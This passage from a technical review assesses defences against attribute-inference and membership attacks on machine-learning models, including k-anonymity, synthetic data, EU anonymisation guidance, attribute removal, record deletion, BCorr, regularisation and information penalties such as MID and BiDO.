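k-anonymity did worst. This version deletes people whose quasi-identifiers are too rare and publishes everyone else's record unchanged, so the attacker can often just look the person up. More data made it worse. On a health dataset, one attack's score rose from 58.6 to 87.1 as the table grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records, because more groups were large enough to publish. Goldsteen and colleagues' method overwrites the records and might well do better, so these figures don't carry over to it directly.

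TabDDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records. Although every row it produces is invented, it exposed the people in its training data about as much as swapping did, so synthetic data is not necessarily anonymous. The small table probably contributed to the exposure, since on the health data the attack on TabDDPM became much weaker with more records (75.1 down to 47.7).

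An attack can still succeed when a generator doesn't memorise. Synthpop's gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the attack still scored 72 on everyone, including people whose data Synthpop had never used. Synthpop removed nearly all of the dataset leak described in the previous section but left the distribution leak. CTGAN and MST reduced both, which may make their data less useful. Across nine methods, tables that were better for training an income classifier also tended to be easier to attack (a rank correlation of 0.63), but with so few methods that could be chance (p = 0.07).

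The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of generator. The three best attacks on any one table usually scored within a few points of each other, whereas a single attack, a random forest, scored from 16 to 52 depending on the table. Special-purpose attacks added little. *DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against published statistics, describes an earlier linear reconstruction attack on synthetic data. When Golob and colleagues tried it on eight yes/no attributes, it scored below the random forest on six. A defender can therefore learn a good deal about the risk by training an ordinary classifier on the synthetic table and testing it on the real people.

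That test should include a comparison with imputation. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) makes this comparison for three generators that build each new row by combining a real record with its neighbours. For each field, the attacker trains one predictor on the synthetic data and another on separate real records from the same population. With SMOTE, a common technique for enlarging datasets, the synthetic data gave better predictions for almost every field. Avatar was slightly less exposed. With Simulant, most fields were easier to predict from the separate real records, so an attacker who already had such records would usually gain nothing from the release.

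A related proposal is to train on encodings instead of records. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, compresses each input to a few numbers chosen to predict the outcome, and argues that recovering the input from them is mathematically impossible. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier was right 98.6% of the time with two-number encodings and 92.4% with the raw images. But the encoder is a neural network trained on the labels, so it had already done most of the classifying. And even if nobody can rebuild the whole input, an attacker who wants one field may still predict it from the encoding, just as the neuron attack predicts ethnicity from ten activations.

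### Whether the resulting model is still personal data

Goldsteen and colleagues also claim that the retrained model is no longer personal information under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that its owner can store and share it freely. This would be valuable if true, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. But a mistake can be expensive. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous, although that case concerned a dataset, not a model.

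The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, set out a test for models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract a training subject's personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. This must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators are to decide case by case, and may expect less testing for an internal model than for a public one.

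The EDPB lists anonymising the training data as a relevant measure, but none of the measures it lists is conclusive. Its opinion names attribute inference among the attacks that an owner might test against, and adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. One Nursery experiment would therefore provide little evidence. An owner who cannot document that the measures worked may be in breach for that reason alone.

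Strictly, the opinion covers only models trained on personal data. If the altered table really is anonymous, a model trained on nothing else should fall outside it, and Goldsteen and colleagues would be right. The claim therefore depends on whether k-anonymity makes a table anonymous in law. The EDPB addressed that more general question in July 2026, in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A table that meets three criteria is safely anonymous, and one that fails any of them needs further analysis:

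- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the table belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match its records to information about the same people held elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use it to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual.

k-anonymity meets the isolation criterion only if it covers every field. In the loan experiment the models used 43 fields and Goldsteen and colleagues anonymised 18. The other 25 stayed as they were, and could easily make a borrower unique. The five-patient table above would also run into the inference criterion, because anyone who knows that the colleague is in it learns the diagnosis.

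The inference criterion exempts conclusions that follow from general knowledge or from data about the population at large, because these are not "meaningful". One way to check is to produce the data again without the person's record and see whether the inference still works. If it does, the inference does not count against the data. The EDPB explicitly applies the criterion to AI models and synthetic data. The exemption puts the draft close to Francis and Wagner's position on population patterns. Most of the warfarin leak would probably be exempt, and so would the inferences about most of Jayaraman and Evans's exposed hospital patients, who stayed exposed after the researchers deleted their records and retrained. A model can therefore be legally anonymous and still help an attacker work out someone's genes. But what the attacker infers about a named person is personal data, so the GDPR can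 still apply to the attacker.

The draft is also stricter than the usual experiments because it counts an attack as effective even if it succeeds against only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell with enough confidence that the answer is right. An average attribute advantage near zero would not rule out such an attack.

Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft follows a ruling of the EU's highest court under which the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. A hospital that keeps the raw records may have to treat its altered table as personal data even if an outside laboratory does not. The hospital also cannot rely only on a contract that forbids the laboratory to re-identify anyone, because the EDPB treats contractual terms as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB expects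 AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and advises owners to repeat their assessments periodically.

None of this is settled law. On 19 October 2026, Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* described the guidelines as a draft open for comment until 30 October. Once final, they are to replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion about models relied. EU institutions were also negotiating the Digital Omnibus, reforms that could change core concepts of the GDPR, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*. The EDPB does encourage the techniques themselves in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which suggest using less personal data in training by anonymising scraped personal data or, where feasible, replacing it with synthetic data.

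## Removing attributes, records and correlations from the training data

Anonymisation makes whole records less precise. A defender who knows which field is sensitive can change the data more narrowly by dropping that field, deleting the records of the people whom the model exposes most, or removing records until the field is less correlated with the outcome. Neither approach changes the training algorithm.

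### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that a task requires, which suggests training the model without the sensitive attribute. This stops Fredrikson and colleagues' attack, CSMIA and LOMIA, which all enter values for that attribute into the model's input. The model also can't memorise anyone's value for the attribute, because those values aren't in its training data.

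The difficulty is that other fields can act as *proxies* for the missing one. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to a religious minority. Its model doesn't use religion, but rates everyone in the north of the city as high risk and everyone else as low risk. Most of the minority live in the north:

| Rating | Minority | Others | Share who belong to the minority |
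|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (north) | 150 | 80 | 65% |
| Low risk (elsewhere) | 50 | 720 | 6% |

Someone who sees only an applicant's rating can now estimate a 65% or 6% chance that the applicant belongs to the minority, depending on the rating, instead of 20%. But an attacker who already knows where the applicant lives, and how the minority is spread across the city, learns nothing more from the rating. More generally, the output of any model trained without the attribute depends only on the other fields, so an attacker who knows those fields and has plenty of auxiliary data could infer the attribute just as well by imputation. The remaining risk comes mainly from people who see outputs without the inputs, or who have too little data to impute well.

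Jayaraman and Evans found race so strongly correlated with ethnicity in their hospital records that they dropped race from the model before testing whether the model leaked ethnicity. Removing only ethnicity from those records would have left race as a close proxy for it.

In *Dikaios*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) compared models trained with and without the sensitive attributes on five datasets. Their attacker sees only the model's output and uses auxiliary records from the same population to train a second model that predicts the attribute from that output. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the attack's success rates on the attribute's two values, so guessing scores 50%.

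| Dataset | Race: in training | Race: left out | Sex: in training | Sex: left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 68% | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 62% | 61% | 56% |
| Use of medical care | 60% | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Law school grades | 83% | 80% | 59% | 53% |
| Credit (age, not race) | 55% | 56% | 66% | 53% |

On average, leaving the attribute out cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 60%, removing about a third of its margin over guessing. Doing so removed most of the leak of sex from the credit model but none from the census model, probably because fields such as occupation and working hours already indicate sex. The study has no imputation baseline, but its attacker doesn't use the other fields, so the results apply to an attacker who sees only the model's outputs.

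Leaving the attribute out helps more when a service also explains its predictions, typically by scoring how much each input field contributed. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained an attack on these scores. When the reoffending model used race, the explanation included a score for race itself, and 95% to 100% of the attack's positive guesses were right. When the model didn't use race, 54% to 57% were right, in data split about evenly between whites and non-whites.

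Duddu and Boutet nevertheless conclude that leaving the attribute out is ineffective, because the attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still averaged about 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats their finding. But always guessing the larger group would score about 0.85 for race and 0.80 for sex, based on the group sizes that Aalmoes and colleagues give for the same datasets, so most of the apparent leak disappears. The clearest exception is again sex in the census data, where 78% to 80% of the people the attack identified as men were men, compared with 68% of everyone.

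A defender should usually try removing the attribute first, because it is easy to test by training the model with and without the attribute and comparing the accuracy. If the accuracy hardly changes, there is little reason to keep the attribute. In cases like warfarin, the accuracy will change, and the defender needs a different defense.

Removing an attribute from the training data has failed if a classifier trained on the model's outputs, explanations or activations still predicts the attribute better than the base rate. The defender can then look for proxies by checking which input fields best predict the attribute, and drop or coarsen those too, though this reduces accuracy somewhat further. These checks require the true values of the attribute for at least a sample of people. A defender who never collected the attribute holds less data, but can't measure how much the proxies reveal about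 it.

### Deleting the most exposed records

If a model exposes only a few people, one possible remedy is to delete their records and retrain it. Jayaraman and Evans tried this with the Hispanic patients whom their neuron attack had found but imputation had missed. In each of five runs, they removed these patients, about 39 on average from a training set of 50,000, then retrained the network and repeated the attack.

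| Average per run | Hospital | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed people removed | 38.6 | 3.0 |
| Removed people who stayed exposed | 23.4 | 2.2 |
| People newly exposed | 10.8 | 0.4 |

After retraining, the hospital model exposed about 34 people instead of 39. About 61% of the removed patients were still exposed, although the new network was trained without their records. This is the main evidence that the attack exploits a leak of the distribution, which exposes these patients because they fit the pattern. The removal also did not weaken the attack overall. For an attacker with 500 auxiliary records, the PPV of its top 100 was 52% before the removal and 54% after it.

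It's less clear why the other 15 or so were no longer exposed. Their own records may have contributed to their exposure, or they may have fallen below the attack's threshold because no two training runs produce quite the same network. The 11 newly exposed patients suggest a fair amount of such chance variation. Retraining on the full data with a different random start would have shown how much, but Jayaraman and Evans report no such control.

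Even when the leak comes from people's own records, deleting those records can make others vulnerable. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes an experiment that removed the 5,000 training examples most at risk from membership inference. Some previously safe examples then became vulnerable to the same attack, which made the removal more than six times less effective than expected. Further experiments ruled out statistical noise, the smaller training set, duplicate examples and the model's limited capacity as explanations.

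*The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility* (2024) reports the same effect in image classifiers after removing three layers of outliers. It attributes this to the model's reliance on unusual examples, which are exposed when the model depends on them unusually heavily. Once the outliers are removed, the model depends more on the examples near the edge of the remaining data. The classifiers also lost accuracy, so the exposed examples had been useful.

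The effect may not be universal. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes it as specific to the algorithm, and tested for it in the filtering defence it proposes for models trained with differential privacy. The test used 1,000 models trained on handwritten digits, half of them with a blank image added to the training data as the easiest target. With the defence, even the most exposed of the other images leaked much less than the blank image had without it. Those models already had noise added during training, so the result is only weak evidence about models trained without noise.

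These studies concern membership inference, where deleting a record at least protects the person it describes, because they are no longer in the training data. But in the hospital test, most of the patients whose records were deleted got no protection, so erasing a record at a patient's request may not keep their ethnicity secret.

Deletion is therefore worth trying only when the attribute advantage is large and the exposed people are few enough that the model can do without their records. After retraining, the defender should rerun the attack on everyone, including the people removed. If the removed people are still exposed, the leak comes from the population pattern and further deletion is unlikely to help. If they are no longer exposed but other people have become exposed, deletion has only shifted the risk.

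### Weakening the link in the most exposed groups

If the leak comes from a pattern, the defender can try to keep the model from learning the pattern so strongly. Kabir and colleagues designed the *balanced correlation defence* (BCorr) against their own attacks on the most exposed groups, after an information penalty during training had failed to protect those groups without a large loss of accuracy. BCorr works as follows:

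1. Choose a non-sensitive field that divides people into groups, such as sex or state, and calculate the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome in each group.
2. Find the group with the weakest correlation.
3. From every other group, draw a sample in which the correlation is equally weak.
4. Train the model on the samples together with the untouched weakest group.

Suppose that marital status is the secret and income is the outcome, and that the correlation between them is 0.4 among men and 0.1 among women. In these invented numbers, the defender deletes only men who fit the pattern:

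| | Men before | Men after | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, high income | 210 | 110 | 110 |
| Single, low income | 210 | 110 | 110 |
| Married, low income | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Single, high income | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Correlation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The defender keeps 400 of the 600 men. In general, when both values of the attribute and both outcomes are equally common, the largest share of a group that the defender can keep is

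$$\frac{1-c}{1-c_{\min}}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the group's correlation and $c_{\min}$ is that of the weakest group. Going from 0.4 to 0.1 keeps two thirds. Going from 0.9 to 0.1 would keep only a ninth, so BCorr costs the most data where the leak is worst.

Kabir and colleagues tested BCorr on Census19 and Texas-100X. For comparison, they also trained models under a *fairness constraint* called equalized odds, which requires a model to make each kind of error equally often in every group. They measured the gap in attack accuracy between the most and least exposed groups:

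| Gap in attack accuracy, in points (CSMIA, LOMIA) | No defence | BCorr | Fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, men and women | 12.5, 15.0 | 2.1, 3.6 | 11.5, 11.9 |
| Census, 51 states and districts | 22.9, 26.8 | 10.9, 7.6 | not tested |
| Hospital, men and women | 12.1, 14.5 | 0.9, 2.5 | 11.5, 13.3 |
| Hospital, 10 patient-status groups | 17.3, 20.5 | 7.3, 4.3 | not tested |

BCorr nearly closed the gap between men and women and at least halved the others. In the tests with two groups, it kept 66.67% of the training data, and the models were about as accurate as before. On the census data, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.9% for men and fell from 78.2% to 77.9% for women. The fairness constraint barely narrowed the gap and reduced accuracy for women to 70.3%. The census results are easier to interpret than the hospital ones because the paper elsewhere treats sex as the secret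 attribute in the hospital data.

The gap shrank because the most exposed state became safer, with CSMIA's accuracy there falling from 73.8% to 62.9%. In the least exposed state, accuracy stayed close to a coin toss (about 51% before and 52% after). This may be close to the best case for BCorr, though. In the attack experiments, Kabir and colleagues selected the census records so that the correlation rose in equal steps from 0 in one state to 0.5 in another. If they kept that arrangement for the defence, the state with the weakest correlation had none, so BCorr removed the correlation from every state.

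BCorr never lowers a group's correlation below that of the weakest group, which in real data may still be substantial. If a gene predicted the dose equally well in every group of patients, BCorr would delete no records and every patient would stay as exposed as before. A defender could choose a target below the weakest group's correlation. This would lower everyone's exposure, but it would also require deleting more data, and the model would learn less about a relation it may need.

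The evidence also comes entirely from BCorr's designers, who tested it against their own two attacks and offer no theoretical guarantee. They report no results against the neuron attack, but they show that BCorr works about equally well on networks with two, three or four layers. A defender can balance groups by occupation or by sex. The designers argue that balancing one is unlikely to make the other worse, but they support this with an example, not an experiment.

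BCorr makes sense when the average leak is tolerable, some groups are much more exposed than others, and the dataset is large enough to lose a third or more of its records. After applying it, the defender should check each group's exposure as well as the gap between groups, and repeat the attack on groups that BCorr did not balance. BCorr has failed if the gap closes but the attack still works well on every group, or if the exposure reappears in groups defined by several attributes, such as married women in one occupation.

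### Whether a fairness constraint can do the same job

The fairness constraint's poor result is not surprising, because it equalised errors between men and women but did not limit how much marital status, the secret attribute, could affect a prediction. A constraint on the secret attribute itself might do better, depending on the definition of fairness.

*Demographic parity* requires the model to give each answer equally often to people with either value of the attribute. For an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no answer, the best achievable balanced accuracy is

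$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". The lender in the earlier example rated 75% of the minority and 10% of the others as high risk, so an attacker could reach 82.5%. With equal rates the attacker could only guess. Equalized odds is weaker protection, because it lets the rates differ as long as the true outcomes do.

This distinction may explain why the same three researchers reached two different conclusions in one year. In *Dikaios*, the effect of fairness methods on attribute inference varied erratically as the minority's share of the data changed, and at least one of the two methods enforced a condition like equalized odds. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) judged fairness by demographic parity and found that the same two methods did protect the attribute,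 with the usual loss of accuracy. Neither study tests an attacker who also knows the person's other fields and could impute the attribute from them.

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 face classifiers for tasks such as detecting smiles, with gender as one of the secrets. Existing attacks did worse on the models trained for fairness than on the originals. But an attacker who could query both versions did much better, because the fairness training had shifted predictions differently for different groups, so the size of the shift helped reveal a person's group. Dropping an attribute or applying BCorr also changes predictions by different amounts for different people, so the same comparison might work against those defenses. A defender who replaces a leaky model should therefore take the old one out of service.

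## Regularisation and penalties on information

A defender who keeps the records as they are can still change how the model learns from them. Training normally minimises a *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the training records. *Regularisation* is any change to training that stops the model from fitting those records too closely. Engineers use it routinely to get better predictions on new data, and three methods are standard:

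- A *weight penalty* (also called L2 regularisation or weight decay) adds the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by a chosen number λ, to the loss. The model then keeps its parameters small unless larger ones clearly improve its predictions.
- *Dropout* switches off a random share of a neural network's neurons at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any particular few.
- *Early stopping* ends training when the predictions on held-back records stop improving.

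All three need little extra computation and come with most machine-learning software. However, they address overfitting, which is only one of the two causes of attribute inference. Several newer methods try to reduce the other cause, influence, by adding a penalty on the information that the model's outputs or inner layers carry.

### Why the leak outlasts the overfitting

Both causes appear in the attribute advantage. For a two-valued attribute whose values are equally common, the formula of Yeom and colleagues makes it

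$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is again the influence, and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the model's typical errors on training records and on other people. If regularisation makes the two errors equal, the advantage is zero whatever the influence. But the attack's success rate on each group can still be far above 50%.

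In these invented numbers, a gene moves the predicted dose by 2 units:

| Model | Error (training, others) | Influence | Attack on training patients | Attack on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 1.0, 2.0 | 2 | 84% | 69% |
| Regularised | 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Regularised, gene's coefficient halved | 1.6, 1.6 | 1 | 62% | 62% |

Regularisation removes the 15-point advantage, but the attack is still right three times out of four. The attack also becomes more accurate on people outside the training data, because the model now predicts their doses better. The risk falls for everyone only in the last row, where the gene has less influence on the prediction.

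A weight penalty can move a model towards that last row, since it shrinks the sensitive attribute's coefficient along with all the others. But the penalty shrinks a coefficient least when the data support it best, and in a case like warfarin the data strongly support the gene's coefficient. Dropout and early stopping don't single out the gene either.

The experiments, though limited, are consistent with this picture. Yeom and colleagues trained regularised linear regressions on 4,819 warfarin patients, with 100 random splits into training and test data, and the attribute advantage grew as the models overfitted more. They also predicted people's ratings of one film from which of 17,769 other films each person had rated. With only 2,416 people, such a model can overfit badly, yet no attack could effectively infer whether someone had rated a particular film, probably because one film among so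 many has almost no influence.

A small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't prove that training records are safe. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training algorithm that adds extra records to the data, computed from the real ones with secret keys. Anyone who holds the keys can query the finished model and learn who was in the training data. On images of handwritten digits, the larger models had a generalisation gap of under 2 points, yet the keyholder's membership test was nearly perfect. This attack matters mainly to defenders who train with someone else's closed software.

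### Ordinary regularisers against differentially private training

Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training and gives a formal privacy guarantee. In *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy*, Lomurno and Matteucci (2022) asked whether ordinary regularisers protect data equally well in practice. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a weight penalty on the last layer, with 20% dropout, with both, or with differential privacy at three values of ε, where a smaller ε means more noise.

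The measure of membership inference was the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. For inversion, a second network was trained to rebuild an image from the classifier's output, and the measure was how far the rebuilt image was from the original.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Membership AUC, average | Change in reconstruction error |
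|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66% | 0.69 | |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 52% | 0.55 | −18% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 54% | 0.56 | −16% |
| Weight penalty | 65% | 0.58 | +74% |
| Dropout | 69% | 0.58 | −2% |
| Weight penalty and dropout | 65% | 0.56 | +64% |

The ordinary regularisers protected against membership inference nearly as well as differential privacy did, with little or no loss of accuracy. The differentially private models took 41 to 50 times as long to train at ε = 2, though much of the extra time came from a software setting chosen to maximise accuracy.

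In the inversion tests, the attacker reconstructed test images from the outputs they produced. A lower error means a better reconstruction, and differential privacy looks worse on this measure. The weight penalty made reconstruction much harder from the layer it applied to, and dropout made it 9% to 28% harder from the layers before the output. These results don't contradict the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about its training records but doesn't cover images submitted later.

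The membership results also don't show that the two kinds of protection are interchangeable. The attacks were simple and off-the-shelf, and an average AUC can look safe while a few people remain exposed. Differential privacy bounds the risk for those few as well, whereas dropout and weight penalties provide no such bound. Lomurno and Matteucci also didn't test attribute inference. The formula above suggests that ordinary regularisation will remove much of the attribute advantage but little of the gain over imputation. Regularisation is still worth using because it adds little overhead, often improves the model, and provides a baseline that any more specialised defence should beat.

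### Penalising what the output reveals

If the leak comes from the relation between input and output, training can penalise that relation directly. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, proposed the best-known penalty of this kind, MID. It uses *mutual information*, written $I(X;\hat Y)$, which measures how much someone who sees the output $\hat Y$ learns about the input $X$. It is zero when the two are independent. The training objective is

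$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(y,f(x))\big]+\lambda\, I(X;\hat Y)$$

The first term is the usual loss and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty can be split into two parts:

$$I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X)$$

$H(\hat Y)$ is the entropy of the outputs, or how much they vary from person to person. $H(\hat Y\mid X)$ is how much the output varies when the model is run repeatedly on the same record. So a model can lower the penalty by giving different people more similar outputs, or by adding randomness to each output. An ordinary model always gives the same output for the same record, so it can lower the penalty only by making outputs more similar.

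A strong enough penalty on information must reduce accuracy. Suppose that half of all patients need a high dose and half a low one. A model that always predicts the right category has to reveal 1 bit about each patient. A model that is right 90% of the time has to reveal at least 0.53 bits, and one that is right 80% of the time at least 0.28. Any information beyond this minimum is redundant, and the penalty can remove it without reducing accuracy. Further reductions make the model less accurate. Confidence scores usually contain a lot of redundant information, while a yes-or-no answer contains little.

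Computing mutual information exactly is impractical, so Wang and colleagues use a different approximation for each type of model:

- **Linear regression:** they estimate the entropy of the predictions from how close together the predictions for the training records lie.
- **Decision trees:** when the algorithm chooses which field to split on, they subtract λ times the entropy of the tree's outputs from each field's score.
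- **Neural networks:** they make one inner layer, $Z$, random and penalise $I(X;Z)$ instead. The output depends on the input only through $Z$, so it can't reveal more than $Z$ does.

They tested attribute inference on the warfarin data, with VKORC1 as the secret, and on a survey of 553 people about steak and risk-taking, with the answer about infidelity as the secret. They trained 100 models at each setting and plotted attack success against model quality. At any given quality, the MID models leaked less than differentially private ones on both datasets. The attack worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data, so MID doesn't seem to help only by reducing overfitting. On the survey, controlling where the sensitive field appears in the tree worked better than MID for the most accurate trees.

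These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare MID with an ordinary weight penalty, which probably behaves much like it for linear regression. If the predictions roughly follow a bell curve, their entropy depends only on their spread. Multiplying every coefficient by the same factor, say 0.5, reduces that spread with the least loss of accuracy. Switching the gene then moves the predicted dose half as far, which weakens the standard attack. But an attacker with a few complete records could estimate the factor and scale the predictions back up, recovering the original model. Wang and colleagues ran only the standard attack on the regression. They also used no imputation baseline, so their curves don't show how much of the attack's remaining success came from the model.

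A practical advantage of MID is that the defender doesn't have to specify which information is sensitive. The penalty covers the whole input, including proxies the defender never thought of. The drawback is that the model discards harmless information along with the sensitive kind.

### Penalising the inner layers instead

In *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) argue that MID's penalty conflicts with its loss, because the loss rewards a strong relation between input and output while the penalty discourages it. They demonstrated the conflict on a face-recognition model with a penalty on the dependence between input and output. Accuracy was about 85% at λ = 5 but only about 0.15% at λ = 20, where the model had learned nothing.

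Their alternative, BiDO, applies to the inner layers $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$ of a neural network:

$$L+\sum_{j}\big[\lambda_x\,d(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\,d(Y,Z_j)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, $d$ is a measure of dependence and $Y$ is the true label. The first term in the brackets penalises each layer for retaining information about the input, and the last term rewards it for retaining information about the label. The aim is for each layer to keep only the information the task needs.

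BiDO needs a measure of dependence that is easy to compute during training, and Peng and colleagues use two. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares all pairs of records in a batch. It is high if records with similar inputs also have similar activations in a layer, and close to zero if the two kinds of similarity are unrelated. Constrained covariance measures the strongest covariation between any smooth function of the input and any smooth function of the layer's activations.

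BiDO is more similar to MID than it sounds. MID's version for neural networks already includes a term that favours keeping information about the label in its random layer, and the collapse at λ = 20 came from a simplified input–output penalty that used constrained covariance. BiDO differs in that it acts on every inner layer and measures dependence directly from the data.

Peng and colleagues tested BiDO only on image reconstruction, using existing attacks that were not adapted to the defence. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the HSIC version lowered the success of a strong attack by more than 29 points and the classifier's accuracy by about 6.

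Judging by its loss function, BiDO should help against attribute inference when the secret is irrelevant to the task, but it probably won't help much when the secret is a good predictor, as in the warfarin data. BiDO can remove details of a face image that the classifier doesn't need, such as the lighting and the background. But a gene that predicts the warfarin dose is information about the label, so the last term of the loss rewards the network for keeping it.

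### Attributes that nobody asked the model to learn

A model can also leak a secret that is irrelevant to its task. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found that networks trained for a simple task also learn to recognise attributes that have almost no statistical relation to it, which they call *overlearning*. Their attacker sees the activations of a network's last inner layer but not the input that produced them. This can happen when a phone runs the first part of a model and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. The attacker runs other records, labelled with the secret, through the same layers and trains a classifier to predict the secret from the activations.

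An attack on a network trained only to tell men from women in photographs correctly inferred a person's race 62% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common race would be right 43% of the time. After the researchers retrained the network on faces of a single race, the attack still succeeded 61% to 62% of the time. The network had apparently learned general features of faces, which are enough to tell races apart.

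Defenders have tried to remove such attributes by *censoring* the inner layer. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator $D$, tries to read the secret $s$ from the layer's activations $z$ while the main network trains to defeat it:

$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\log p_D(s\mid z)-\log p_C(y\mid z)\big]$$

$E$ is the part of the network that produces $z$, and $C$ is the part that predicts the label $y$ from it. The weight γ sets how much hiding the secret counts relative to getting the label right. Another method replaces the discriminator with information terms and maximises

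$$I(z;y)-\beta I(z;x)-\lambda I(z;s)$$

The first two terms are those of MID's neural-network version, and the last one penalises information about the secret specifically.

Song and Shmatikov tested both methods:

| Task, secret | Commonest value | Attack: uncensored | Attack: adversarial | Attack: information penalty | Task accuracy (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records: illness, age band | 16% | 33% | 32% | 27% | 84%, 80%, 83% |
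| Faces: gender, race | 43% | 62% | 53% | 53% | 90%, 90%, 88% |
| Faces: gender, identity | 1% | 34% | 30% | 11% | 99%, 98%, 98% |
| Places: indoors or outdoors, type of scene | 1% | 31% | 13% | 2% | 91%, 91%, 90% |
| Tweets: author's age, author | 7% | 38% | 34% | not tested | 76%, 58%, not tested |

They conclude that censoring can't prevent overlearning. Their results for adversarial training largely support this. On the health records, which are the closest to the data in most attribute inference tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 4 points and barely reduced the leak. They had removed age from those records beforehand, so the attack relied on proxies for it.

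The information penalty did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It reduced the leakage of scene type almost to the level of guessing while lowering accuracy by under 2 points, and it cut the recognition of individual faces by two thirds. The results seem to depend heavily on the dataset, so a defender can't assume the penalty will work or fail without testing it.

Increasing the penalty didn't fix the weaker cases. With a larger γ, the gender classifier leaked more information about race, and the researchers suggest this happened because the simulated attacker had come to dominate training. A larger λ didn't reduce the leak from the networks for health records and faces, and it stopped them from learning their task at all. Only β, the general penalty on information about the input, reliably reduced the attack's success, but it could also prevent the network from learning.

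Earlier studies had reported better results for adversarial censoring on some of the same data. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the earlier studies' weaker attack on the censored layer, which used logistic regression, a simpler model than the discriminator used in training. They instead attacked with a network as powerful as the discriminator. They also trained a "de-censoring" step, which converts censored activations into approximations of uncensored ones before the attack. This step raised the attack's accuracy at inferring race under adversarial censoring from 53% to 59%, close to the 62% achieved without censoring.

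Attacks on inner layers have since become stronger. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate how common the secret attribute is in the target's training data, then use the estimate to balance the records on which they train the attack. In one of their examples this raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 89%, so a defender who tested only the basic attack would have seen no leak.

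These findings apply to attackers who can see a model's activations. An outsider who sees only predictions has much less information, and keeping the activations private is simpler than censoring them. Song and Shmatikov also assume that the attacker doesn't know the rest of the health record. An attacker who does know it might impute the age band about as well without the model, but they didn't test this.

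### Fairness training as censorship of the output

Demographic parity is the fairness rule that requires equal rates of "yes" in every group. It makes a model's answer independent of the secret, as censoring does for an inner layer, so $I(\hat Y;s)=0$. This helps explain why Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet found that models trained for demographic parity protected the attribute against someone who sees only the outputs.

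The protection doesn't extend far beyond that attacker. A model's inner layers can still encode race even when its output is independent of race. Demographic parity also limits only the average difference between groups, so the attribute can still influence one person's prediction. For example, the lender's model rates the north of the city, where most of the religious minority live, as high risk. If the model may use religion, it can equalise the rates by rating minority applicants as lower risk than neighbours with the same record. Religion then has an influence it didn't have before, and an attacker who knows the other fields can look for it by trying each value for religion. Equal rates are a reason to expect less leakage from the outputs alone, but the defender still has to run the direct attacks.

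### When the penalty misses the exposed groups

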